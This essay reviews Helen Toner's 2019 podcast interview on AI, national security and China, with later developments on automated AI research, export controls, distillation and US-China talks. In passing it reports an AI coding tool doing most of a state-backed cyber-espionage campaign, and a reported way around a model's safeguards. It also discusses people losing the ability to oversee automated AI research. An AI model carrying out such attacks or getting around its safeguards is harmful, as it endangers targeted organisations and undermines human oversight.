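# Helen Toner on AI, national security and China: the 2019 80,000 Hours interview

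## The interview, its speaker and the idea of a general-purpose technology

Episode 61 of the 80,000 Hours Podcast is an interview with Helen Toner, an Australian researcher on artificial intelligence (AI) and national security. It is about how the United States should treat AI as a technology, and how far rivalry with China should shape that treatment. 80,000 Hours is a non-profit that advises people on careers in which they can do good, and its podcast covers large social problems and the jobs in which listeners might work on them. Rob Wiblin, then the organisation's director of research, asked the questions, and Keiran Harris produced the episode. They published the recording and a transcript on 17 July 2019 as *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). The conversation has four parts: AI policy, the think tank Toner had just helped to found, careers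 in the field, and China.

The think tank is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington, where Toner was director of strategy. She had earlier been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where she advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI. Between the two jobs she lived in Beijing for nine months, studying Chinese for 20 hours a week and looking into the country's AI research and industry as an affiliate of Oxford University's Center for the Governance of AI. She told Wiblin that she felt "in no way qualified" to call herself an expert on China, rated herself an advanced beginner in machine learning, and noted that she had never worked in the US government. She added that in Washington she still often knew more about China or machine learning than most other people in the room.

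Toner joined the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in September 2021 (OpenAI, 2021). She lost her seat in November 2023, when OpenAI reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive the board had dismissed, and formed a new board without her. She became interim executive director of the think tank CSET on 2 September 2025, according to its *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025), and has since become its permanent executive director.

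### How CSET began

Georgetown started CSET in January 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, spread over five years. Wiblin called the grant Open Philanthropy's largest up to then. Toner first explains the founding by the demand for analysis in Washington, where officials have to respond to dozens of subjects and struggle to tell good analysis from cliché when a technical one like AI comes up. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, made the same point in Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*, saying that the demand for policy analysis of AI had "grown much faster than the supply".

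Matheny was a large part of the case for funding the center. He had directed IARPA, the agency that funds research for the US intelligence services, and he sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created in 2018. Open Philanthropy's staff asked leaders in defence and intelligence about his reputation before recommending the grant. Its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* says that they would have to reconsider their support if he left. Georgetown offered a name respected in Washington on security matters, a faculty with expertise across the field, and connections to decision-makers. Toner also credited the dean of its School of Foreign Service, who was keen to have the center.

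CSET chose to work only on AI for its first couple of years. The founders had considered biotechnology, but they thought the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security was already doing that work very well. Toner said CSET might change subject if AI were to "do a bit of a blockchain" and become irrelevant. AI stayed relevant, and in 2021 Open Philanthropy made two further grants, of $8 million and $38.9 million, which brought its total funding for CSET above $100 million.

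Wiblin disclosed at the start of the episode that CSET's biggest donor also supports 80,000 Hours. Toner had previously worked for that donor, so her current employer, her previous employer and Wiblin's employer were all connected by funding. The donor's staff wrote on the grant page that heavy government involvement in AI, especially regulation, might be premature and harmful, and that they believed CSET shared their caution. Toner's warning in the interview against broad restrictions on AI research closely matches that view. Because of these ties, agreement among host, guest and donor is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent sources. This doesn't make Toner wrong, and Wiblin does press her, particularly on whether anyone can predict the effects of policy work.

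### The hearing of 7 June 2019

Some weeks before the recording, Toner had testified to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, and much of the interview's first part revisits her testimony. Congress created the commission in October 2000. According to the commission's *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019), its task is to monitor what trade and economic ties with China mean for American national security, report on this every year, and recommend laws or administrative action. Toner understood it as a check that Congress set up while China was entering the World Trade Organization and the two economies were becoming more closely linked. Its members' job is therefore to ask about risks, and she praised their questions.

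The transcript of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019) shows what Toner was arguing against. Commissioner Thea Lee opened by warning that continued American leadership in technology "is not guaranteed". Her co-chair, Robin Cleveland, feared that American universities and companies could become unwitting partners in military-civil fusion, the Chinese government's programme for linking commercial production and research institutes with the armed forces. The hearing's agenda listed AI as one of several technologies in which China might pull ahead, alongside advanced materials, batteries and nuclear power.

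Toner thought that AI did not belong on such a list. She told Wiblin her main message was that AI is much broader than a particular rocket or aircraft, and that commissioners who saw it as "a widget that they need to lock safely within the US's borders" would recommend the wrong policies. The usual way to keep a technology within the country is through export controls, which are legal limits on sending goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or persons. They can also apply inside the country. When a foreign national joins work on a controlled technology in an American laboratory, that legally counts as a "deemed export".

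### What machine learning is

Toner spent a good part of her seven minutes before the commission explaining what "AI" covers. She called it an umbrella term for ways to get computers to do things that seem smart. For a long time the main way was to write rules by hand, such as "if this happens, do that." Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked this way.

Machine learning replaces the handwritten rules with examples. Engineers give the computer many inputs paired with the right outputs, such as photographs labelled with what they show, and use statistical techniques to find the connections between the two. The field boomed from about 2012, largely because of deep learning, which uses many-layered networks of simple computing units and is very good at recognising patterns. In the interview, "AI" and "machine learning" mean nearly the same thing.

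Her examples for the commission included the voice assistant Siri, self-driving cars, Netflix recommendations, medical imaging and Google Search. Each, she said, draws on a different subfield of AI research. A rule that Congress wrote against "AI" with one worrying use in mind could therefore cover many others. Jeffrey Ding, an Oxford researcher on the same panel, called this confusion the "AI abstraction problem". People use "AI" for anything from fuzzy branches of mathematics to swarms of drones, and he argued that nobody can sensibly say which country is ahead when the term is so loosely defined.

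### General-purpose and dual-use technology

Toner's written testimony uses the economic concept of a general-purpose technology, one that "has the potential to significantly affect all sectors of society and the economy". Electricity and information technology are the standard examples. Economists abbreviate the term to GPT, which is unrelated to OpenAI's models of that name.

She contrasted this with dual-use technology, a term that generally refers to technologies with military uses that also have some civilian ones. Her examples were nuclear energy, rocketry and biotechnology. The two ideas overlap, since armies also use electricity, but military use is a major part of a dual-use technology and only a small part of a general-purpose technology's uses and the value they create.

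Because of this distinction, limits on rocketry fall mostly on things that a government has reason to guard, while limits on AI research as a whole, only a small part of which is sensitive, would fall mostly on medicine, transport, translation and other work that no one wants to stop.

Military uses can be a small share of AI's uses and still be large, so the definition alone does not show that AI matters little to armies. Toner never argued that it did, and electricity, her own example, greatly changed warfare. The line between the categories is also less clear than the examples suggest. Toner grouped biotechnology with rockets, but most of its uses are in medicine and farming, so by her own test of proportion it could easily belong with electricity.

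Senator James Talent, one of the commissioners, worried during the question period that Beijing could let Americans develop the foundations and then take them. Toner shared the concern but thought people had the wrong kind of thing in mind. A researcher who learns an outstanding formula for rocket fuel can take it home and use it at once, but she said much of America's strength in AI isn't portable in this way. Researchers everywhere were building their systems on TensorFlow and PyTorch, free software platforms from Google and Facebook. This worldwide use benefited the two companies and the United States, though the advantage depended on researchers continuing to use the platforms. Elsa Kania, the third witness on the panel and a research fellow at CSET, added that the Chinese government had begun to launch competing open platforms.

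### The comparison with electricity

Wiblin brought up the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, which people in Washington often make, and Toner said that electricity was a better one. In the early twentieth century, electricity made electrically powered weapons possible, but these were a minor part of its effect on armed forces. It also changed how they communicated, moved, and organised logistics and supply. She expected AI to spread through military systems in the same way, and thought that both outside critics and the Department of Defense paid too much attention to autonomous weapons. She guessed that people looking back in 50 or 100 years would see more importance in how the department stored its data, how the data moved between teams, and what the teams could do with it.

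The comparison with electricity also suggests that AI would spread gradually. Offices had to be wired before they could use electric devices, and Toner thought AI looked similar. Wiblin added that if the US government had to rebuild many systems to benefit from AI, its use might lag far behind what was technically possible. Toner agreed that this could happen. She expected the armed forces to adopt machine learning first in personnel, finance and logistics, where they could buy commercial products and where a failure would not lose a battle. Because adoption would be gradual, she found it odd to ask which country would "get" AI first, as if it arrived on a particular day. She thought it was better to ask who would put it to widespread use, and for what.

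Toner offered the comparison between AI and electricity as a way of thinking, and she had not studied the history. She had been looking up books on electrification just before the interview, and when Wiblin asked how far the parallel went, she promised to get back to him. He also thought the parallel raised an awkward question for her own profession, because if AI is like electricity, perhaps everyone ends up with it and the course of events is hard to steer. He wondered whether an institute studying electricity and security in the late nineteenth century could have changed anything. Toner replied that such an institute might at least have thought through particular effects in advance, such as what fast, reliable contact between commanders and distant units would make possible. She did not know how much of this anyone had done at the time.

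### Replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics"

Toner's quick test for a claim about AI policy was to replace "AI" with "advanced statistics" and see whether the sentence still made sense. She thought she had picked it up from Ryan Calo of the University of Washington.

Replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics" turns the sentence "The United States must keep its AI out of China's hands" into "The United States must keep its advanced statistics out of China's hands." The second version is plainly hopeless, because statistics is a body of methods that anyone can learn from published papers, Chinese researchers already know it and add to it, and there is no single thing to keep. Wiblin got the point at once, saying, "We have to keep the t-test for ourselves." The original sentence has the same faults, but they are harder to notice because "AI" sounds like the name of a machine.

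Wiblin then gave a counterexample from the Second World War, when the Allies wanted to know how many tanks Germany was making. The Germans had given their tanks sequential serial numbers, so the highest number found on a captured or destroyed tank set a minimum for the total, and the spacing of the numbers helped show how far the total exceeded it. As Wiblin remembered the story, the Allies regarded the method as an advantage worth keeping secret. Toner answered that this was one application of statistics, closer to a single machine-learning model or the dataset for training a critical system, and that keeping statistics in general from spreading would be far harder.

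Her reply shows how to repair the policy sentence. "The United States must keep the program that picks out targets in its drone footage away from China" still makes sense after the swap, because a statistical program for finding targets is a specific thing with an owner and a military purpose. The test helps readers notice when a claim moves from one such program to the whole field. It is a poor guide to how powerful the technology might become, since "advanced statistics" makes almost any prediction sound faintly silly. Toner herself expected machine learning to play a growing part in breaking into computer systems, and calling it statistics doesn't make that forecast sound any more likely.

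### Where the comparison breaks down

When Wiblin asked how AI differs from electricity, Toner pointed to the research community. The people who work on machine learning advance the technology and find new uses for it, and she knew of nothing comparable in the history of electrification. They also move easily between countries, as she stressed in her testimony, so a government has to consider how they will react to its policies. Her case against broad restrictions relies heavily on this feature of AI, which electricity lacked.

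Wiblin had expected a different answer. Electricity is what economists call a rival good, meaning that two people cannot use the same unit of it. Software has no such limit, so millions of people could be running a good algorithm soon after someone writes it. AI might therefore transform things faster than electricity did, because it needs less new physical infrastructure. Toner agreed that this could be right.

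That concession seems to conflict with her earlier remark that AI, like electricity, has to be built in from the ground up, but the two are consistent if they describe different steps. Copying a finished system takes almost no time, while reorganising a hospital or an army around it can take years. Which step limits the speed of adoption will vary by use. Toner expected AI to be integrated into cyber operations sooner than into tanks, because software is easier to change than hardware and the American system for buying new hardware is very slow.

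## The case against calling it an AI arms race

In an arms race, rivals hurry to acquire a decisive military capability. If AI spreads at different speeds through thousands of separate systems, as Toner expected, it is hard to say what the United States and China would be racing to get. Wiblin admitted that he often used the phrase "arms race", along with the comparison to nuclear weapons, because it was the easiest way to explain why anyone should care about AI and strategy. He thought AI might transform relations between countries as nuclear weapons had, but perhaps in a quite different way.

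Toner disliked the comparison, and over the course of the conversation she gave several reasons for doubting the talk of a race. She never set them out as one argument, so the arrangement into four premises here is a reconstruction and not her own:

1. AI is not a single thing that a state either has or lacks.
2. The systems of 2019 were too brittle for battlefields, and cyber operations would feel the effects of AI first.
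3. The Chinese government was making a serious push in AI, but its public reasons were economic and its main concern was control at home.
4. China's huge store of consumer data gave it no general advantage, because data serves particular tasks.

### Counting warheads

Toner called nuclear weapons "almost the pinnacle" of a discrete technology. An analyst can ask whether a country can build them and, if so, how many it has and of which types. A government that can check what weapons its rival has can also plan to counter them. Toner saw no equivalent for AI, which she described as software that gradually improves and needs less human involvement. Even the question of whether a country uses AI in its military systems has no clear answer.

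Limiting the question to autonomous weapons doesn't help, because it is unclear which weapons count as autonomous. Toner asked whether the category includes land mines, which explode without anyone choosing the moment, or missile-defence systems that can fire automatically. Any count of autonomous weapons depends on the answer, and rival governments would have good reasons to answer differently.

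She still thought people could learn from the early nuclear age. When Wiblin asked for a past success in her field, she named RAND, the think tank whose analysts worked through the logic of nuclear deterrence early in the Cold War. As an example of failure, she cited the First World War, when commanders had no theory of what machine guns would do to men attacking trenches. She thought better foresight might have saved many of those men.

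Wiblin later suggested that AI might look more like one thing if researchers found a way to build systems that learn language and general principles of reasoning, and can then take on unfamiliar tasks as people do. Toner replied that this was "not something that I consider in my day job", though it was interesting to read about on weekends. She thought Washington's scepticism was healthy, and CSET had to produce work useful for near-term decisions.

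Systems of roughly this kind are now ordinary products. The same language model can write software, translate a contract and work through a proof. Toner's work now also covers the subject. She is listed as first author on a CSET workshop report about whether AI will automate research into better AI, and in August 2026 she commented on the same question in TIME magazine, according to CSET's *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (2026).

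The July 2025 workshop brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) concluded that automated AI research is a potential source of "major strategic surprise". In the most dramatic case, AI does a growing share of the research, each improvement speeds up the next, and a productivity gain of 20 percent grows to tenfold, then a hundredfold, then more. Much of this could happen secretly inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems were used outside it. A country whose companies started a few months early might gain far more than a few months' advantage, including in cyber operations and military strategy.

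The participants disagreed about whether this would happen. The gains might be too small to feed further gains, so that capabilities level off. Or some tasks might be hard to automate and slow overall progress, as in Amdahl's law in computing: if AI made 90 percent of the work instantaneous, the remaining 10 percent would still limit the overall speed-up to ten times. Human researchers might also keep finding new kinds of work that the machines could not yet do. Toner and colleagues warn that evidence may not settle the matter in advance, because each camp can explain away findings that don't fit its view. If a model is clumsy with a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects fast progress will blame its tools and expect better software to fix the problem soon, while a sceptic will see a sign of limited intelligence.

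This weakens the first premise, but it doesn't make the nuclear comparison sound. Being first could matter in a way that it did not for electricity, but only if progress compounds and the resulting systems work well outside AI research. A lead would also be much harder to observe than a weapons test. A government could count its rival's warheads, but it might not know how far its own AI companies had got.

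Being first might bring an advantage, but that doesn't make it wise to hurry. Participants at the same workshop discussed how automation would make people less able to understand and control the research and give them less time to react. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, interprets their letter as a claim that the companies are close to full automation. If the employees are right about that, they know the state of the race better than anyone else, and they asked for a way to slow it.

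### Battlefields and computer networks

In 2019 Toner thought machine learning was poorly suited to combat. Battlefields change quickly and unpredictably, and enemies try to deceive whatever is observing them. The systems of the time were easy to fool and made strange errors that were hard to explain. She expected autonomous weapons to arrive eventually but thought it "definitely premature" to put them at the centre of the discussion.

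Toner was more confident that AI would play a growing role in hacking. Machine learning does well where a system can practise and get fast feedback. An attacker could simulate a rival's network and let a program learn to find weaknesses and erase its tracks. A robot, by contrast, has to gather much of its experience slowly in the physical world. She said she was not an expert in cybersecurity, and she did not believe that hackers were using machine learning widely yet. As far as she knew, even the entrants in the Cyber Grand Challenge, an automated hacking contest that the US defence research agency DARPA ran in 2016, had not used it.

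Her expectation about hacking has held up well. *Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes one case. A group that the company judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding tool against about thirty organisations, and the AI did most of the work. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent was arguing that American companies must keep their lead, so he had a reason to stress the danger, but his account is consistent with Anthropic's.

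Battlefield use also came sooner than a listener might expect from her remarks. Armed forces now use AI to sort through imagery and intelligence and to suggest targets. In Ukraine, engineers have fitted small drones with software that keeps them on a target during the last part of the flight, when jamming may have cut the link to the pilot. Kateryna Bondar (2025) described this work in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The engineers avoided much of the brittleness by making the task smaller. A person usually still picks the target, and the software only has to follow it briefly. Cheap drones also bypassed the slow purchasing system that Toner expected to delay an autonomous tank.

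So the second premise was a fair description of 2019, but it soon stopped being a good argument against worrying about weapons. By November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had taken up the subject, and Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also put it more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. Neither version defines what counts as major or how much involvement is enough. Toner's question about the land mine applies to this agreement as much as it did to counting autonomous weapons.

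### What Beijing wanted

Wiblin suspected Americans might have imagined the race and asked whether China was really making a huge push to lead in machine learning. Toner said it was, and she had no doubt that China was taking "more concerted and more serious action than the US government". But she had noticed in Beijing how little people talked about a race. The public discussion was almost entirely about AI as an economic opportunity, though she warned against drawing strong conclusions about motives from what a government tells outsiders.

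Toner also thought that Americans too easily cast China as a new Soviet Union that wanted to spread its ideology across the world. In her view, the Chinese Communist Party's main goal was stability and control at home. That goal might lead it to develop surveillance tools and then use them internationally, or to spend so much attention and money on control that it had less left for foreign affairs. She found the second more logical but allowed that either could be right. Wiblin suggested that there need not be much conflict if America left China's internal aims alone. Toner would not go that far, and pointed to Taiwan, the South China Sea and the changing balance of naval forces.

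In discussing surveillance, Toner described the Chinese government's use of AI in Xinjiang, where it was holding Muslims in camps, as one part of a much larger apparatus that she found "extremely concerning". She thought Western coverage had exaggerated the social credit system, a set of plans for rating the conduct of people and firms that was still at the prototype stage. The fascination with it drew attention away from the camps and from everyday censorship. On the messaging app WeChat, for instance, a message to a friend might never arrive.

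Xinjiang had also changed how she saw some of her earlier work. She was one of 26 authors of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how criminals, states and others might misuse the technology. The authors wanted a document that people everywhere could support, with clear villains, and they framed "malicious use" in a way that excluded state surveillance. By 2019 she thought such surveillance would be much harder to leave out.

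Toner doubted the further claim that Chinese surveillance, including the systems that Chinese companies sold abroad, threatened American security. She had not heard a full version of that argument that she found compelling, and suggested that a response based on human rights might make more sense. Wiblin worried instead that easy surveillance technology might tempt the United States to surveil its own people. Toner agreed that this was a real concern, but said it was usually not what people in Washington meant when they worried about the spread of authoritarianism.

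The trouble with this premise is that two countries can enter an arms race without wanting one, if each fears what the other might be building. Toner made much of this objection herself. Wiblin suggested that slow bureaucracies in both countries might calm things down, since neither could suddenly equip its forces with AI. She agreed only in part, saying that a military's job is to be paranoid and that the United States had repeatedly underestimated how fast China could develop new capabilities. She also repeated a story about 1914, which she had not checked, in which one army began boarding its trains and the others felt they had to follow. If something similar can happen with AI, the economic tone of Beijing's announcements is only limited reassurance.

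Later evidence about China's motives is thin. In September 2026 the two governments discussed AI within their trade consultations for the first time, and China's commerce ministry announced it, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This is only weak evidence that China sees AI in economic terms, because Washington had agreed to the same arrangement and a commerce ministry would not be expected to discuss military plans. The US has spoken more openly of a contest. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

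### Is data the new oil?

A popular argument in 2019 held that China would win an AI race because it had more data. Toner credited the investor Kai-Fu Lee with its best-known form, that if data is the new oil, China is the Saudi Arabia of data. The reasoning was that China's enormous population and weak privacy rules let its companies collect vast amounts of consumer data, and since data is an input to AI, China should end up with better AI.

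Wiblin objected that anyone can copy data, whereas a barrel of oil can be burned only once. Toner added that data, unlike oil, is mostly not an all-purpose input. Purchase records help a company recommend products but would do little for a program that finds vehicles in satellite photos. She thought the systems most important to security would mostly have little to do with consumer data. Satellite and drone imagery seemed to her far more relevant, and there the United States had "a massive lead".

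Toner acknowledged that the issue was not simple, because researchers were getting better at transfer learning, in which they train a system on one body of data and then adapt it to another problem. She also said that the chat logs of huge numbers of consumers might be somewhat useful for understanding language.

Her caveat about language has held up better than the main point. Companies train language models on a broad mixture of text, and these models can help with programming, law, medicine and military planning. General text is therefore much closer to an all-purpose input than anything Toner had in mind. Lee's conclusion still does not follow, because much of the text comes from the public web, which developers in both countries can collect, so a large population of consumers gives China no obvious monopoly.

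Specific data may matter again at the next stage. Toner and colleagues discuss "last-mile" data, the many real-world examples that a general model might need before it performs well at a particular job. AI companies have plenty of data about their own research but much less about running a factory or a hospital. If that shortage persists, a system that could automate AI research might still take a long time to change anything else, and Toner's old question about who has which data, and what they can build with it, would still be worth asking.

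### How far apart are the two countries?

Jeffrey Ding addressed China's position more directly at the commission's hearing, arguing that China was not about to overtake the United States in AI. In his view, America had structural advantages in research quality, several important subfields, and the foundations others build on, such as chips and software frameworks.

In a January 2026 analysis, the research institute Epoch AI combined many tests into one index of model capability and found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American. Chinese models had reached the same level an average of seven months later, with delays ranging from four to fourteen months.

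Ding was right that China would not soon take the lead, but a seven-month gap is small for a country that lacked those structural advantages. Ding also urged caution about broad claims to leadership, and that caution applies here. The figure compares general-purpose models, so it is little evidence of which country has better drones or uses AI more in its factories. China may be further behind on chips. Bessent said in November 2026 that it was "probably many years behind", though as an official defending American restrictions he is not a neutral judge.

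How much a seven-month gap matters depends on whether automated AI research will compound, which is disputed. If it does, the gap could matter a great deal. If AI instead spreads the way electricity did, seven months hardly matters compared with the years a ministry or an army needs to reorganise.

### One part of a wider rivalry

Toner preferred to treat AI as one aspect of a larger competition between the United States and China. China was growing richer and militarily stronger, which had consequences for America whatever happened in machine learning. She said AI could seem "glamorous and exciting" and so take up more of the discussion than it deserved.

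Toner worried that Washington gave too much thought to stopping China's rise and too little to whether it could do so. If China was going to keep rising, she thought the task was to work out an international balance that included a stronger China and was still acceptable to the United States. She pointed out that the United States had been a global hegemon without a rival for only about thirty years. She wanted policymakers to think about US interests instead of US supremacy, and she knew the idea was still "a little bit heretical". Wiblin suggested the word "accommodation", which she didn't much like.

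This is the most durable part of her case because it depends least on what AI turns out to be. It leaves open what to do if supremacy in AI proves to be a real interest, as it might if the first country to automate AI research gained a lasting advantage. The workshop's findings make that possibility harder to dismiss than it was in 2019. They also give both countries a shared interest in avoiding systems that nobody controls, and the two would have to talk to each other to act on it.

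When Toner returned to the 80,000 Hours Podcast in 2025, she said that the US and Chinese governments were "barely talking". But during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round due in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts saw value in the working groups, though the summit brought no major breakthrough. The White House said that the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", which makes it sound even more like a single thing that one country could get first.

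Bessent set out the purpose of the talks in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and to warn each other directly of serious incidents. The agreement on human involvement in military decisions followed at the Shenzhen summit later that month. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that large disputes over AI chips and export controls remained.

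In 2019 Toner criticised the Trump administration for warning allies that the Chinese telecoms company Huawei was a security threat, then suggesting that it might settle the matter as part of a trade deal. She said that mixing the two made American security warnings harder to believe. The 2026 AI dialogue carries a similar risk because it began within the trade consultations, and either government could hold back on safety to gain something on tariffs or chips. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, with their tariff truce still unsettled.

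## Restricting research and competing for researchers

In June 2019, Toner advised the commission against keeping foreign researchers out of the entire AI field or putting export controls on all AI research, because she expected such broad restrictions to leave the United States weaker. Both measures are obvious options for a government that sees AI as a weapon its rival might copy.

Toner thought containing any particular piece of AI research would be very hard because researchers published almost everything freely online. They also didn't think of their field as military. Rocket engineers know that a rocket is basically a missile and expect their work to stay in the country, but she thought AI researchers would see similar rules as an unjustified obstacle, and they could leave. She expected Americans to look to Canada or Britain, while Chinese or Russian researchers might go home. The US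 would then lose some of its best people without keeping their ideas from anyone.

The two kinds of restriction largely overlap because of the rule on deemed exports. Toner joked that when a foreigner joins a controlled project, the technology is "being exported into their foreign brain". If the controls covered all of machine learning, a Chinese doctoral student in California might need a licence to join her supervisor's project.

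Wiblin vaguely recalled a precedent in which the US controlled encryption methods that everyone overseas already used. Toner didn't know the case, but he was largely right. The US treated strong encryption as a munition until 1996, so American companies shipped weakened software abroad while foreign programmers wrote strong encryption of their own. The US government dropped most of the limits in 2000.

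Toner gave state hacking tools as an example of software that does stay secret. She thought secrecy was easier for these tools because the work has few other uses. She said computer security researchers might be less willing to "sit in a windowless basement" for the National Security Agency if they could also transform healthcare and education.

### The reaction to GPT-2

As evidence that researchers would resist restrictions, Toner cited the reaction to GPT-2, a language model that could write convincing passages of text. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but at first released only a much smaller version because people might misuse the full one. Although the company explained that it was acting for the public benefit, the research community was, in Toner's words, "pretty outraged". She reasoned that a government restricting publication would probably handle it worse and provoke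 a stronger reaction, which would drive a significant number of researchers to work elsewhere. Those who stayed would make slower progress because they could no longer read each other's work or share platforms and benchmarks.

Toner applauded OpenAI for starting a discussion about when to hold research back, and she did not defend complete openness. She objected only to having the government lead that discussion.

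The GPT-2 episode made researchers angry, but that doesn't show they would emigrate. They have since put up with much more secrecy. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or how it had trained it, and researchers kept taking jobs there. Perhaps they accept secrecy from an employer that pays them well but would resent it if a government imposed it.

There is better evidence that mobile people respond to government policy. *Global Talent Flows* (Kerr, Kerr and colleagues, 2016) describes research by Takao Kato and Chad Sparber on a fall in the number of skilled-work visas. Applications to American universities from the affected countries fell, as did the applicants' test scores, relative to those from a few countries that the change did not affect. The applicants were prospective undergraduates, not AI researchers, but they responded as Toner's argument predicts.

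### The order of 12 June 2026

The US government eventually applied a nationality-based control to general-purpose AI models. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the US and, as Fortune (2026) reported, the company's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone that night.

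The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the technique had turned up only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. The legal basis for the order was also odd. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that the Commerce Department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied the order to foreigners of every nationality. The essay adds that Anthropic might escape the order because the regulations exempt software that is already widely disseminated.

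The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that Anthropic's customers could also commit a deemed export if a foreign employee used a controlled model indirectly, for instance through an internal tool that passed requests to it. CSET called this use of export controls unprecedented in its summary of *Anthropic got hit by export rules nobody understands* (2026), a Verge article that quoted CSET researcher Hanna Dohmen. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review.

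Much of this fits Toner's warning. A control aimed at foreigners also cut off Americans, because the company could not separate its users by nationality at short notice. CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on transatlantic policy, argued that the order hurt the people defending computer networks while Chinese competitors gained ground. Eighteen days is too short, though, to learn whether researchers would leave the country over such rules. And one part of the episode counts against her view that AI would be extremely hard to contain, since a single letter took two of the world's most advanced models offline within hours.

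### Closed models and distillation

The letter could do this because the models ran on Anthropic's own computers. In 2019 Toner could fairly say that researchers shared nearly all their innovations. The leading American companies now sell access to their best models but keep the trained parameters (weights) private. Toner agreed that a state might protect a specific system with an owner, and a closed model is much closer to that. Her claim that nobody could contain AI research therefore holds better for general methods than for the most advanced products.

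Closed models can still be stolen. In Toner's 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Wiblin asked whether the US was on track to stop China from taking its best models' weights, and she answered "No." Keeping out a sophisticated state is extremely difficult. Her best hope was that China would see so little difference between closed and open models that it wouldn't bother to steal a closed one. She still wanted better security, because less capable thieves, such as terrorist groups, might otherwise succeed too.

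A rival can also learn from a model without stealing it. In distillation, developers put many questions to a strong model and train their own on its answers. The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) that three American security agencies had accused companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba of doing this on an "industrial scale". Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official said Washington considered distillation the main reason that Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

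Either way, a company that sells a model's answers also passes on some of the model's capabilities. To prevent that completely, it would have to stop serving anyone who might share the answers, and the June order shows how quickly a restriction on some customers can extend to everyone.

The most capable models that anyone can download now come from China. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, describes DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot as cheaper, customisable competition for closed American models. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping encouraged openness but also called for "security and controllability", and Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. In October the Chinese government proposed AI export controls of its own. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the proposal as a sign that Beijing can cut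 off the supply, though it isn't doing so now. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, expects that China's most powerful models will not stay freely downloadable.

Toner's view of openness has become more specific. In 2025 she still thought wide sharing was the right starting point, and she supported a project to produce strong American open models. But she wanted developers of the most advanced systems to wait perhaps six to eighteen months before releasing the weights, so that they could test a model while they could still withdraw or change it.

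Her essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) relies on the same idea of buying time. The cost of reproducing an AI capability falls quickly after someone first achieves it, so she argued that trying to keep dangerous capabilities in a few hands would fail, or would need very intrusive control over computing. She proposed preparing defences during the "adaptation buffer", her term for the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. If a new model can find software flaws, for example, defenders can use the buffer to repair them before criminals can easily get similar tools. As in 2019, she doubts that anyone can stop AI from spreading, but she now sees real value in slowing its spread.

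### Controls on chips

Chips, which did not come up in the 2019 interview, have since become the main target of American export controls on AI. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It also barred Americans from helping Chinese factories produce advanced chips.

Toner's testimony borrowed an approach to deciding what to control from Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America. Sacks favoured a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a short list of technologies vital to national security. In the interview, Toner added that it must be possible to restrict the technology and that the people who work on it must accept the need to do so. Together, these ideas raise three questions about the chip controls.

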